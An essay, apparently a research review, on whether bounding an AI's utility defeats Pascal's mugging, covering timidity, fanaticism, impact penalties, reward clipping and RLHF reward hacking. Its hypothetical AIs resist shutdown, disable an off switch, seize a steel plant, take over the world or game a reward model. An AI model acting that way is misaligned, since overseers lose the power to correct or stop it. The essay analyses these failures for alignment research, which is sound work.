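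Yudkowsky rejects McGee's conclusion. In *Trust in Bayes* he compares the series to an offer to name any whole number and receive that many dollars. Every number is worse than the next one, so there is no best answer, but it doesn't follow that people should stop caring about money at some point. He argues that the right decision about an infinite series need not be the limit of the right decisions about its finite parts. He also points out that bounding utility doesn't remove such puzzles. Suppose an agent's utility can't exceed 1, and someone offers it 0.5 today, 0.75 if it waits until tomorrow, 0.875 if it waits another day, and so on. Waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

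Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give an example without any probabilities. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts, since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. God makes the same offer at the end of each day in Hell, and the man keeps accepting, so he never leaves. They argue that Dutch books have no force in infinite cases, and they call bounding utility a "craven line of retreat" that they would take only as a last resort. On their view, a perfectly rational agent may need the power to bind itself to avoid a sure loss. This is a problem for an AI that makes its decisions one at a time and can't bind itself.

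McGee's series of bets seems a weak argument for bounding utility, since agents with bounded utility face similar traps. The first twenty bets are more worrying, because an AI could be offered them in practice and would end up almost certain to lose.

### When expected utility has no value at all

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved a result that requires only one decision. De Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an idealised agent that takes actions and receives perceptions in turn. He makes these assumptions:

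- The agent's utility depends only on the complete sequence of its perceptions.
- The agent gives a probability above zero to every computable environment, which means every rule that a computer program could follow to turn the agent's actions into perceptions.
- A computable function gives a lower limit, above zero, for the probability of each of these environments. For example, the environment that program number i describes might have a probability of at least 1/2^i.
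- For any number, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees a utility above that number. Every computable utility function without an upper limit meets this condition.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, expected utility is always undefined. The agent then can't use expected utility to choose between any two policies.

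The proof depends on how quickly the output of short programs can grow. If all programs are numbered, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it stops. No computable function can stay above B forever. If one did, a program could look up its own number, compute the function for that number, and print something larger.

De Blanc turns each program into an environment. The environment replays everything the agent has already seen, runs the program, and then shows the agent perceptions worth at least as much as the number printed, whatever the agent does. The utilities of these environments grow as fast as B, but their probabilities can't shrink that fast because of the computable lower limit. So infinitely many of these environments have a utility greater than one divided by their probability. Each adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge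 to a finite value. More experience doesn't solve the problem, because these environments match everything the agent has observed.

No real AI can consider every computable environment, so the theorem describes an ideal that researchers might try to approximate. De Blanc finds the first assumption, that utility depends on perceptions, the most philosophically questionable, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. If utility depends on something else, the theorem doesn't apply, although the expected utility may still fail to converge. He also suggests an uncomputable utility function, which can be unbounded and still have a finite expectation, but no program could calculate such a function. Another option is to give some environments a probability of zero, but then the agent could never learn from evidence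 that it lived in one of them. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

Unbounded utility can have a finite expectation if very good outcomes are unlikely enough. Suppose each planet in the universe is worth 1 unit, and the chance that there are exactly n planets is 1/2^n. Utility then has no upper limit, but its expectation is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, but its axioms imply that utility is bounded. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, replaced that restriction with a weaker condition that allows unbounded utility and covers normal distributions and any other distribution with a finite average.

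In a comment on Christiano's post, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant writes that unbounded utilities on these terms feel "basically okay" to him. But the prior (the set of probabilities an agent starts with) then has to be chosen to suit the utility function. In the planet example, the prior probability of more than a thousand planets is about 10^−301, although astronomers have already found several thousand. Garrabrant thinks that under the standard prior over all computable possibilities, a computable utility function has to be bounded for its expectation to converge. A finite expectation also doesn't make an agent less fanatical, because the agent will still pay a mugger who promises enough utility to make up for how unlikely it thinks he is to deliver it.

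### Christiano's impossibility results

Paul Christiano's argument doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* begins with preferences between lotteries, and shows that they can't satisfy three conditions at once:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: starting from an ordinary outcome, there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would always give up a prize for a coin toss between the next prize and the ordinary outcome, and would give up the ordinary outcome for a coin toss between it and the smallest prize.
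- Dominance: if the agent improves every part of a lottery and keeps the probabilities of the parts the same, it prefers the new lottery.

Suppose a lottery gives a ½ chance of the ordinary outcome, a ¼ chance of prize 1, a ⅛ chance of prize 2, and so on. A second lottery replaces each of these results with a coin toss between the next prize up and the ordinary outcome. The agent prefers each coin toss to the result it replaces, so by dominance it must prefer the second lottery. But in the second lottery, the chance of prize 1 is half of ½, or ¼, the chance of prize 2 is half of ¼, or ⅛, and so on, while the ordinary outcome again has a ½ chance. The two lotteries are identical, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

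Some people avoid the problem by treating all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, which means giving up dominance. Christiano objects that an agent who did this wouldn't care about receiving an extra dollar in every possible outcome, or about doubling the chance of every good outcome.

His next result needs less than dominance, but assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. It only requires that if every part of a lottery is better than some fixed outcome, the whole lottery is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. For example, suppose an agent has a ½ chance of 1 unit, a ¼ chance of −3, a ⅛ chance of 9, a 1/16 chance of −27, and so on, where 0 is the status quo. Multiplying each payoff by its chance gives

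0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + …

If the agent pairs the payoffs from the beginning, every pair has a negative total, so the lottery is worse than the status quo. But if it sets the first payoff aside and pairs the rest, every part has a positive total, so the same lottery is better.

Christiano came to have some sympathy for people who reject even this weaker kind of dominance, so he added a version with another premise. If the agent is indifferent between some outcome and each part of a lottery, it must be indifferent between that outcome and the whole lottery. Let the payoffs be 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same chances as before. Multiplying each payoff by its chance gives ½, −½, ½, −½ and so on. Grouping these terms in pairs makes the lottery exactly as good as the status quo, but setting the first term aside and pairing the rest makes it better. This version also requires preferences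 to be transitive, so that if B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. It also requires that an even chance of a better or a worse lottery rank between the two.

All these proofs use lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Several commenters, including Garrabrant, reply that an agent's preferences need not cover every such lottery. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees only that expected utility represents preferences between lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano answers that infinite lotteries are hard to exclude. If a child could face infinitely many different decisions in life, each with finitely many outcomes, then the parents' choice of how to raise the child already has infinitely many possible outcomes.

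Another commenter suggests that physics may allow only finitely many outcomes, because data has a maximum density and anyone can affect only a limited region of spacetime. This would also bound utility, since any utility function over finitely many outcomes has a highest value, but the bound might be too high to prevent Pascal's mugging.

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities, though he admits that people may not be able to choose how they feel about extreme outcomes. For anyone who insists on keeping them, he suggests no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty and building some other theory of choice. This is a serious drawback for an AI designer, since no such theory is ready to use. A bound has drawbacks too, including timidity, the refusal of a vastly better payoff because its probability is slightly lower, but it lets the AI compare every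 lottery.

### More people instead of happier ones

A per-individual cap alone doesn't stop the mugger, because he can promise more people instead of a happier one, as the stranger did when he offered many copies of Alice. The other arguments also work with people as the payoff. In the St Petersburg game, the casino could create 2^n people who each count for 1 unit, and the expected total would still be 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Christiano's prizes could be populations, each three times as large as the last. De Blanc's theorem also applies if the AI measures the total from its perceptions.

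The designer could combine the cap with the earlier limit on how much population size can count, which multiplies average utility by a factor that never reaches 1,000. With each person's utility capped at 10, no population can score more than 10,000, so if nobody's utility is below zero, a promise with a 10^−15 chance of being kept is worth at most 10^−11 units. The AI would then refuse the mugger, but the combination also gives the whole objective an upper limit.

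## What a bounded objective gets wrong

An AI with a bounded objective can refuse Pascal's mugger because, past a certain size, a larger promised reward is worth hardly any more to it. For the same reason, it refuses some offers that seem excellent.

### Timidity near the limit

Suppose an AI gives a future with n good lives a value of 1 − 1/n², and an empty future a value of 0. A guaranteed future with ten good lives scores 0.99. A 90% chance of more lives and a 10% chance of an empty future scores at most 0.90, however many lives there might be. The AI therefore prefers ten guaranteed lives to a 90% chance of ten billion. If ten billion people already existed and faced a 10% risk of extinction, it would let all but ten of them die to remove the risk.

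The problem persists even at better odds. A guaranteed thousand lives scores 0.999999, so the AI prefers it to a 99.9999% chance of any number of lives. Any objective with a ceiling makes an AI this timid in some choices. Some outcome scores more than 99% of the ceiling, and the AI won't exchange it for a 99% chance of anything, however good, if the other 1% scores 0.

A designer can reply that 1 − 1/n² is a badly chosen curve, since it uses up 99% of the available value on the first ten lives. With n/(n + 10^10), ten certain lives score about a billionth and a 90% chance of ten billion scores 0.45, so the AI takes the gamble. It turns down 90% gambles, however large the prize, only when it can secure at least 90 billion lives. The designer can move the timidity to numbers the AI will seldom deal with, but can't get rid of it.

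### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that the alternatives to timidity are also bad. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and cutting the chance by 0.1%. Each trade looks like a large improvement, but after 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and will almost certainly die without getting any extra life.

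Every theory that ranks such gambles must have at least one of three faults. It can be timid, and advise against some trade no matter how many years the devil adds. It can be fanatical (Beckstead and Thomas say "reckless"), and recommend every trade in the series. Or it can be non-transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A finite series of these trades can take the probability from 1 down to any figure above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the long shot at the end of the series must be better than the certain good at the start, which makes the theory fanatical.

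This proof doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. An agent that does is timid if its utility has an upper limit and fanatical if it doesn't. An agent that is cautious about risk still has to be one or the other. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent gives a chance p a smaller weight r(p), so a chance p of payoff y scores r(p) × u(y), which still grows without limit if u does. An agent that ignores the most extreme outcomes when they are improbable enough is timid in a stranger way. If its threshold is one in 100,000, it considers a slightly smaller chance of creating 10^80 lives no better than a slightly larger chance of creating one.

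A bounded agent handles the devil's trades fairly well. If it values y years at y/(y + 1,000,000), it accepts the first nine trades and holds a ticket with a 99.1% chance of giving it a billion years. It refuses the tenth, which would exchange this for a ticket for ten billion years. Missing out on the larger prize seems a small loss compared with ending up with a worthless ticket.

Another case from Beckstead and Thomas is harder to defend. A raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An upgrade would raise that to 10,000 lives in 99% of winning cases but lower it to 999 in the other 1%. Each further upgrade multiplies the large number by ten and lowers the small number by one. An AI that values n lives saved at n/(n + 10^10) accepts upgrades until the large number is 10^22, then refuses to raise it to 10^23. It gives up a 9.9% chance of saving 9 × 10^22 more people to avoid a 0.1%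 chance of saving one person fewer.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a choice between two options whose outcomes depend on a fair coin toss. On heads, the first option creates a huge number of happy lives and the second creates far more. On tails, the first gives one person a headache and the second gives two people one. If the huge number of happy lives already brings utility close enough to its upper limit, the first option ranks higher because it avoids the second headache. A lower limit has a similar effect, since the chance of one more lollipop can then outweigh an equal chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives.

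The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values Are Huge*, responds to the paradox by declining to choose among the three faults. He regards decision theory as a tool that people can do without when it gives bad results, as they did for most of history. This may be good advice for a person, but an AI built to maximise an objective can't follow it unless its designer has specified when to stop maximising and what to do instead.

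A designer who rejects the bound because it makes an AI timid has to accept the faults of fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show that these faults don't depend on expected utility either. If preferences are transitive and a gamble that never turns out worse than another is at least as good, a fanatical theory ranks some gamble above every prize that gamble could yield. It also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite good.

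### Gambles that are better for everyone

A bounded objective can also conflict with the interests of the people it is supposed to serve. Kosonen proves that a bounded function of total welfare violates Harsanyi's premise that one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Economists call this premise the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out.

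In the simplest case, only Alice exists, and the AI values a total welfare of w at w/(w + 10). The AI can give her a welfare of 10 for certain, which scores 0.5, or an even chance of 30 or 0, which scores ½ × 0.75 = 0.375. It therefore chooses the certain 10, even though the gamble has a higher expected welfare, 15 rather than 10. If higher expected welfare is better for Alice, the AI has acted against the interests of the only person affected.

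A saturating per-individual cap has the same fault, because when there is only one person, applying the curve to that person's welfare is the same as applying it to the total. With a hard cap of 10, the AI also prefers the certain option, because it counts that option as 10 and the gamble as 5.

One reply is that caution may also be in Alice's interest. If w/(w + 10) correctly describes how good gambles are for her, the certain 10 is better for her and the AI has served her well. This answers the objection to per-individual caps, provided the designer uses the right curve for each person, but it isn't enough to defend a bound on the whole objective.

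Kosonen shows why by adding other people. Suppose an AI can give Alice either a welfare of 10 for certain, or a gamble that gives her 90 if a coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails. Whatever the AI does, 99 strangers each have a welfare of 10 on heads and 0 on tails.

| Option for Alice | Total on heads | Total on tails | AI's expected score | Expected utility for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 1,000 | 10 | 0.745 | 0.500 |
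| 90 or 5 | 1,080 | 5 | 0.662 | 0.617 |

If the coin lands heads, the strangers' welfare brings the total so close to the limit that another 80 units for Alice add less than 0.001 to the score. If it lands tails, her loss of 5 units lowers the score by 0.17. The AI therefore chooses the option that is worse for Alice and the same for everyone else. Under a per-individual cap, the strangers would add the same amount to the score of both options, so they would not affect the choice.

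Any other curve would have the same problem if it has both a ceiling and a floor and always gives a higher total a higher score. Consider a gamble with an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's welfare by some fixed amount. If an objective ranked this gamble at least as high as leaving her alone, whatever everyone else's welfare, each equal step up in the total would add at least as much to the score as the one before. The score would then rise without limit as the total rose. If the objective always ranked leaving her alone at least as high as the gamble, the score would fall without limit as the total fell. A bounded objective must therefore rank the gamble higher at some levels of everyone else's welfare and lower at others, even though the gamble is equally good or bad for Alice at all of them.

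The bound also makes the AI care whether people do well at the same time. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of a welfare of 10 and a 50% chance of 0. If they always get the same result, the expected score is ½ × 20/30, or 0.33. If exactly one of them gets 10, it is 0.5. The AI would give up some of their welfare to ensure that only one of them gets the good result, even though this doesn't improve either person's chances.

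The philosopher Pietro Cibinel notes that, under weak assumptions, the ex ante Pareto principle implies that the objective must be a sum of individuals' gambling utilities. The only other main premise is that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. A designer who accepts both principles can bound the objective only by limiting each individual's utility and the number of individuals. Kosonen mentions average utility as another way to avoid the conflict, since an average of bounded utilities is bounded without any further transformation. But averages have other problems when the population can change.

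A defender of bounds might question the principle itself. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out. Suppose a fair draw between Ann and Beth gives the winner 3 units of welfare and takes 1 from the loser. Ann and Beth each expect to gain 1 unit, so the draw seems better for everyone. But if we describe them as "the winner" and "the loser", the loser is certain to be worse off. This is a problem for the principle in large groups, but it seems to do little to defend the AI in the first example, where Alice is the only person however we describe her.

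The defender can also point out that a major rival, the view that we should ignore tiny probabilities, has the same problem. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air above a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and the chance that the falling bullet hits any particular person is tiny. If we ignore chances that small, the shot is better for each person, although it will probably injure somebody. Anyone who holds this view must therefore either reject the ex ante Pareto principle or approve of the shot. Kosonen concludes that the principle gives no reason to prefer this view to a bound.

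### Happy lives in ancient Egypt

The 99 strangers, who might have lived thousands of years ago, changed what the AI did for Alice, although it could do nothing for them. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that anyone who avoids fanaticism has to let remote events that no choice can affect, including events in ancient Egypt, influence how they rank their options.

Suppose an AI counts all the good lives in history, N billion of them, and values the total at N/(N + 10). It can add 10 billion good lives for certain, or take an even chance of adding 30 billion or none. If there were no good lives in the past, the certain option has the higher expected value, 0.5 to 0.375. If there were 100 billion, the gamble does, 0.919 to 0.917. The AI prefers the certain option below 20 billion past good lives and the gamble above it. If its count of past good lives outside Egypt were just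 below 20 billion, it would have to find out how many ancient Egyptians had good lives before it could choose.

The curve 1 − exp(−N/10) avoids this particular result. Each past good life reduces the value of every possible future gain by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The certain 10 billion then beats the gamble however many good lives were lived in Egypt.

This works only if the past gives no information about the payoffs. Kosonen describes a choice, based on an example from Beckstead and Thomas, between creating many good lives if humanity's past was great and creating a few if it was mediocre. Suppose the AI uses the exponential curve and is 99.9% sure that there have been 200 billion good lives. It gives a 0.1% chance that there were only 10 billion and that earlier historians made up the rest. One option adds 10 billion good lives if the histories are true. The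 other adds a million if they are false. The first raises the expected score by about 1.3 × 10^−9 and the second by 3.7 × 10^−8, so the AI chooses the second. The bound therefore makes the AI act on a remote possibility, which is what its designer introduced the bound to prevent.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that for every timid theory, there are cases in which unaffected lives have this sort of influence. Their example uses inhabitants of another galaxy, but the argument would also work with unaffected people next door.

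Someone who believes that additional good lives matter less when there are already many may not see this as a fault, since on that view the number of past lives is relevant. Kosonen finds that view odd. But she also argues in her thesis that the objection rests on a principle, separability, that can't hold in full generality alongside stochastic dominance. Separability is the principle that we should ignore whatever our choice doesn't affect. Stochastic dominance is the principle that we should prefer an option if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. If she is right, removing the bound wouldn't let an AI ignore ancient Egypt in every case. Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell have also criticised the Egypt argument, and Wilkinson (2023) defends it against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

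Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism often know how they would rank two gambles if they learned more, yet don't rank them that way now. An AI that maximises the expectation of a bounded function doesn't have this problem. If one option would have the higher expected score whatever the AI learned, that option already has the higher expected score before the AI learns anything.

### Setting the limit

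Nobody has a good method for choosing the limit. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that a limit low enough to affect decisions looks like indifference to how many people are at stake, while an enormous one makes no practical difference.

We can test a bounded objective on the button from the previous section, which risks a secure future of 10^16 people for a one in a million chance of 10^23. Suppose the AI values N people at N/(N + L), where L is the population at which this value reaches half its limit.

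| L | Score for the secure future | Score for pressing the button | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | Secure future |
| 10^22 | 1.00 × 10^−6 | 0.91 × 10^−6 | Secure future, narrowly |
| 10^30 | 10^−14 | 10^−13 | Button |

With L at 10^30, the AI acts much as it would without a limit. With L at 10^10, it doesn't press the button, but a future with 10^12 people already scores 0.990, so the AI wouldn't accept an extra 1% risk of extinction to make that future ten thousand times larger.

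A value of L in between doesn't give sensible results everywhere. With L at 10^22, the AI refuses the button, but it would give up 10,000 certain lives for a 2 in 10^18 chance of creating 10^24 people. It is fanatical when the certain good is small and timid when it is very large. Kosonen points out that a bounded agent would still pay a mugger something, and could lose everything if the mugger kept coming back.

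Blair replied to the commenter that the limit should be very high, above what humanity could hope for if advanced AI turns out well, though not wildly higher. That answer may be enough for Blair's purposes, since the post doesn't offer the bound as a practical guide. But a designer has to choose a number, and a limit that high would leave many low-probability gambles attractive.

The same commenter expects that anyone approaching the limit would care less and less about each new thing, until nothing seemed worth doing. This objection seems weaker, because multiplying every remaining gain by the same small number doesn't change the AI's choices. As long as the curve keeps rising, the AI still prefers the better of two certain outcomes.

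### Not knowing where the limit is

A designer who can't decide on a limit might let the AI assign probabilities to several possibilities and maximise the weighted average. This can make the AI vulnerable to the mugger again, just as doubt about a limit on welfare can. If the AI gives even a 0.1% chance to the view that value has no limit, the mugger's earlier promise of 10^99 units, which has an expected value of 10^84 on that view, still contributes 0.1% of that, or 10^81, and the AI hands over the wallet.

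Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is a general problem for agents that treat uncertainty about value the same way as uncertainty about facts. If such an agent gives any credence to a fanatical theory, it must be fanatical itself.

Being certain that some limit exists doesn't guarantee a ceiling on a payoff's average value either. Suppose the AI gives a ½ chance to a hard cap of 2, a ¼ chance to a cap of 4, a ⅛ chance to a cap of 8, and so on. A payoff of 2^m units then has an average value of m + 1, so 1,024 units are worth 11 and about a million are worth 21. The average has no upper limit, even though every cap is finite. It has a ceiling only if the expected cap is finite. If the chances of the caps 2, 4, 8 and so on are instead ¾, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, the expected cap is 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3, and no payoff can have an average value above 3.

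Some approaches to uncertainty about value avoid the problem, such as having the AI act only on the theory it finds most probable. But if it were 51% confident in a bounded theory and 49% confident in an unbounded one, a slight change of opinion could turn it from timid to fanatical.

The designer could instead write a fixed limit into the objective, so that the AI has nothing to be uncertain about. This works if the designer is willing to commit to that number. An AI that has to learn people's values from their behaviour would still be uncertain, because ordinary choices reveal very little about how anyone would compare 10^20 lives with 10^30.

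## Capping an AI's own reward or goal

A fixed limit is easiest to write into an objective when the AI has one narrow job, such as making paperclips or filtering spam. The limit alone doesn't make the AI stop gathering resources once it has done enough, though a designer might hope it would.

### Ten paperclips

Suppose an AI scores 1 if it makes at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise. It makes ten, counts them, and is 99.9% sure it has succeeded, so its expected score is 0.999. If it builds a machine to recount the paperclips and replace any that are missing, it will be 99.99% sure, and its expected score rises by 0.0009. The objective doesn't penalize building the machine, so the AI builds it. It then has a reason to build a second machine, guard the paperclips, and stop people from switching it off before it has finished checking.

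An AI whose goal is capped at ten paperclips gains nothing by making an eleventh. It may still cover the planet with counting machines, because each recount makes it slightly more certain that it has ten, and a maximiser takes any gain, however tiny, that has no downside.

Even a small penalty changes this. Suppose each machine lowers the score by 0.00001 and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first machine adds 0.0009 and the second 0.00009. The third would add only 0.000009, which is less than the penalty, so the AI stops after two. If it scored 1 for every paperclip instead, it would keep building machines as long as each one could make at least one more paperclip. The cap therefore makes a small penalty effective, but the designer has to think of everything that should be penalized. If building machines lowers the score but using land doesn't, the AI will use as much land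 as it likes.

The cap also discourages risky plans. Suppose the AI could seize a steel plant, which would guarantee success unless people noticed and destroyed everything it had made. If there is a 1% chance of that, the plan has an expected score of 0.99, and the AI does better by leaving the plant alone. An AI that scores 1 per paperclip and could make a million in the plant would expect 990,000, so it would seize the plant. But if the chance of failure is one in 100,000, the capped AI expects 0.99999 and seizes the plant too. A more capable AI has more plans that almost never fail, so the cap restrains it less.

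### Charging for impact

A bound is more useful in combination with a general charge for changing the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ (mu) sets how much impact matters. They want u to be bounded, with a score near the maximum fairly easy to reach, so that the AI never accepts a large penalty in exchange for a large success.

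For example, suppose u lies between 0 and 1 and μ is 1. An AI that does nothing scores about 0. A plan with an impact of 5 scores at most −4, so the AI rejects it. If u were instead the number of paperclips, a plan with the same impact that made a billion of them would score almost a billion. With the bounded u, the AI never accepts an impact above 1/μ, even for a gamble with an enormous prize.

The impact penalty also limits how far the AI will go to become more certain. Suppose a quiet plan makes the ten paperclips with 99.9% confidence and has an impact, R, of 0.0001. The recounting machine adds at most 0.0009 to the score, so with μ = 1 the AI builds it only if it adds less than 0.0009 to R. If the designer raises μ to 1,000, the machine must add less than 0.0000009 to R. At μ = 10,000, the penalty for the quiet plan itself is 1, which is more than the plan adds to the score, so the AI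 does nothing.

Whether this works depends on how the designer measures R. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is turned on with the world in which it never was. To give the second world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The two worlds will always differ in the positions of countless particles, so R has to exclude differences that don't matter. It should also exclude important effects that nobody could have predicted from the AI's choice, such as a very close election being decided because the AI served a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast.

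Their first measure uses millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates the probability of every possible combination of values, both with the AI on and with it off. R is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination. They hope that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of these facts. An extremely powerful AI might be able to take over and then set each fact to its expected value, so the penalty has to deter it before it begins.

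This formula can miss large changes when the number of combinations is huge. Suppose that without the AI a trillion combinations are equally likely, and with the AI a trillion different ones are. No single combination's probability has changed by more than one in a trillion, so R is almost zero even though none of the original combinations is still possible. Adding up all the differences and halving the result gives 1, the highest possible value, so a sum would be a better measure than the largest difference.

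Armstrong and Levinstein intend the penalty R to have no upper limit, but neither the largest difference nor the halved sum can exceed 1. With either measure, the weight μ has to be greater than the whole range of u. If μ were 0.5, the penalty for taking over the world would be at most 0.5 and success would still add 1, so an AI without a lower-impact plan would take over. An unlimited penalty would bring back the problem of Pascal's mugger, because the AI might do something drastic to avoid a tiny chance of an enormous impact. A limited penalty with a large μ seems safer.

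They also suggest other measures. One takes a large set of utility functions, including ones that represent what people care about, and measures how much each one's expected value depends on whether the AI was on. Another measures how much data from the world fifty years later an ideal observer would need to reach ten-to-one odds that the AI had been on, or that it had been off. In their formula, R is the share of the data needed. R is higher for an AI that leaves fewer traces, so a designer would have to reverse the scale before using it as a penalty.

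A low-impact AI may also be of little use, since useful results such as a cure for cancer would change the world a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the particular effects people want, which they think are easier to describe than all the effects people don't want.

### Agents that aim for the middle

Stuart Armstrong's *Agents that don’t become maximisers* describes another way to discourage extreme plans. Its agents maximise f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f rises in some places and falls in others. For example, f could be 1 when expected utility is between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this f would reject plans with expected utility above 6 as well as those below 4.

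Some AI researchers argue that almost any agent able to rewrite its own program will turn itself into an expected utility maximiser. Armstrong claims that his agents generally won't. In his example, there are three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, one is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. Always taking the better one gives it 5, 10 or 10, an average of 8.33, while always taking the worse one gives an average of 1.67. To average 5 with fixed choices, it can choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, or the reverse in all three cases. An expected utility maximiser can't have these circular preferences. The six fixed policies without circular preferences all average below 4 or above 6. Choosing at random also gives an average of 5.

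These agents differ from satisficers, which accept any expected utility above a threshold. A satisficer can turn itself into a maximiser and still meet its goal, because maximising always reaches the threshold if anything can. One of Armstrong's agents would overshoot its range if it became a maximiser.

Suppose the paperclip AI aims for an expected score between 0.8 and 0.95. A plan with a 90% chance of success meets this target, so the AI gains nothing by raising that chance to 99.99%. It doesn't need to build counting machines, but it may still build them. As Armstrong admits, the AI could also mix an extreme plan with a useless one, using a random number to take over the world with 90% probability and otherwise do nothing.

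A reader suggested setting a range for the variance of utility as well as for its average. This might help with some goals, but not with the ten-paperclip goal. If the score can only be 0 or 1 and the chance of success is p, the variance is p(1 − p). Every plan with a 90% chance of success therefore has a variance of 0.09, whether it is quiet or extreme.

It also matters that the agent applies f after taking the expectation. If it applied f to each outcome first and maximised E(f(U)), it would be an ordinary maximiser with a different utility function. It would then try to become as sure as possible that the outcome was in the right range, so it would again build the counting machines.

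Taking the expectation first creates a different problem, because the agent's expectation changes whenever it learns something. In the discussion of *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, someone imagines an agent that wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Such an agent should avoid watching a videotape that would settle the matter. If its confidence is 0.3, it might ask someone unreliable to watch the tape and describe it vaguely, hoping to end up inside the range. A designer would hardly want an AI to avoid evidence about whether its plan is working. The same discussion includes a warning that the design is "highly unstable" and will usually rewrite itself into something else. Armstrong therefore claims only that his agents avoid becoming maximisers, and they may still change in other ways their designer didn't intend.

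### Clipped rewards in video games

In reinforcement learning, a training program calculates a number called the reward from the AI's behaviour, then adjusts the AI to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Designers often limit the reward, usually to make training work better. This limit doesn't guarantee that the trained AI has a bounded goal, or that it aims for reward at all.

A well-known early case is DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) clipped the reward for each change in score to between −1 and 1 during training. Scores rise by single points in some games and by hundreds in others. DQN learned by correcting its predictions of future reward, so larger rewards would have caused larger corrections. Clipping therefore let the researchers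 use the same learning rate for every game.

They acknowledged that clipping had a drawback, because DQN could no longer distinguish rewards of different sizes. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet is worth 10 points and eating a ghost at least 200, but both counted as 1. Eating 21 pellets scores 210 points, and so does eating one pellet and a 200-point ghost. After clipping, the first gives a reward of 21 and the second a reward of 2. The limit was so low that it removed the differences between ordinary rewards as well as extreme ones.

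Limiting each reward doesn't limit the total, since a long game can contain any number of rewards. DQN's objective was bounded because it also discounted future rewards, giving each step's reward 0.99 times the weight of the previous step's. The total could not exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

If an AI aimed to maximize this bounded total, it would still have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose it receives the maximum reward at every step but has a 0.1% chance per step of being switched off for good. Its expected total is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. Disabling the switch would raise this to 100. A higher limit on rewards would only multiply both totals by the same factor.

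### Bounded rewards in training from human feedback

Developers of language models limit rewards to counter reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training, the language model learns to write answers that score highly because of those mistakes.

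*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of reward hacking. When a user asked for an introductory slide about chip design in aerospace and defence, the trained model replied with technical and cosmic vocabulary that made no sense. When another user asked how the cost of a Caribbean trip compared with a trip to Las Vegas, the model praised Caribbean beaches at length and never compared the prices.

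Their method replaces the reward model's score r with a number between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(r − r_ref) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

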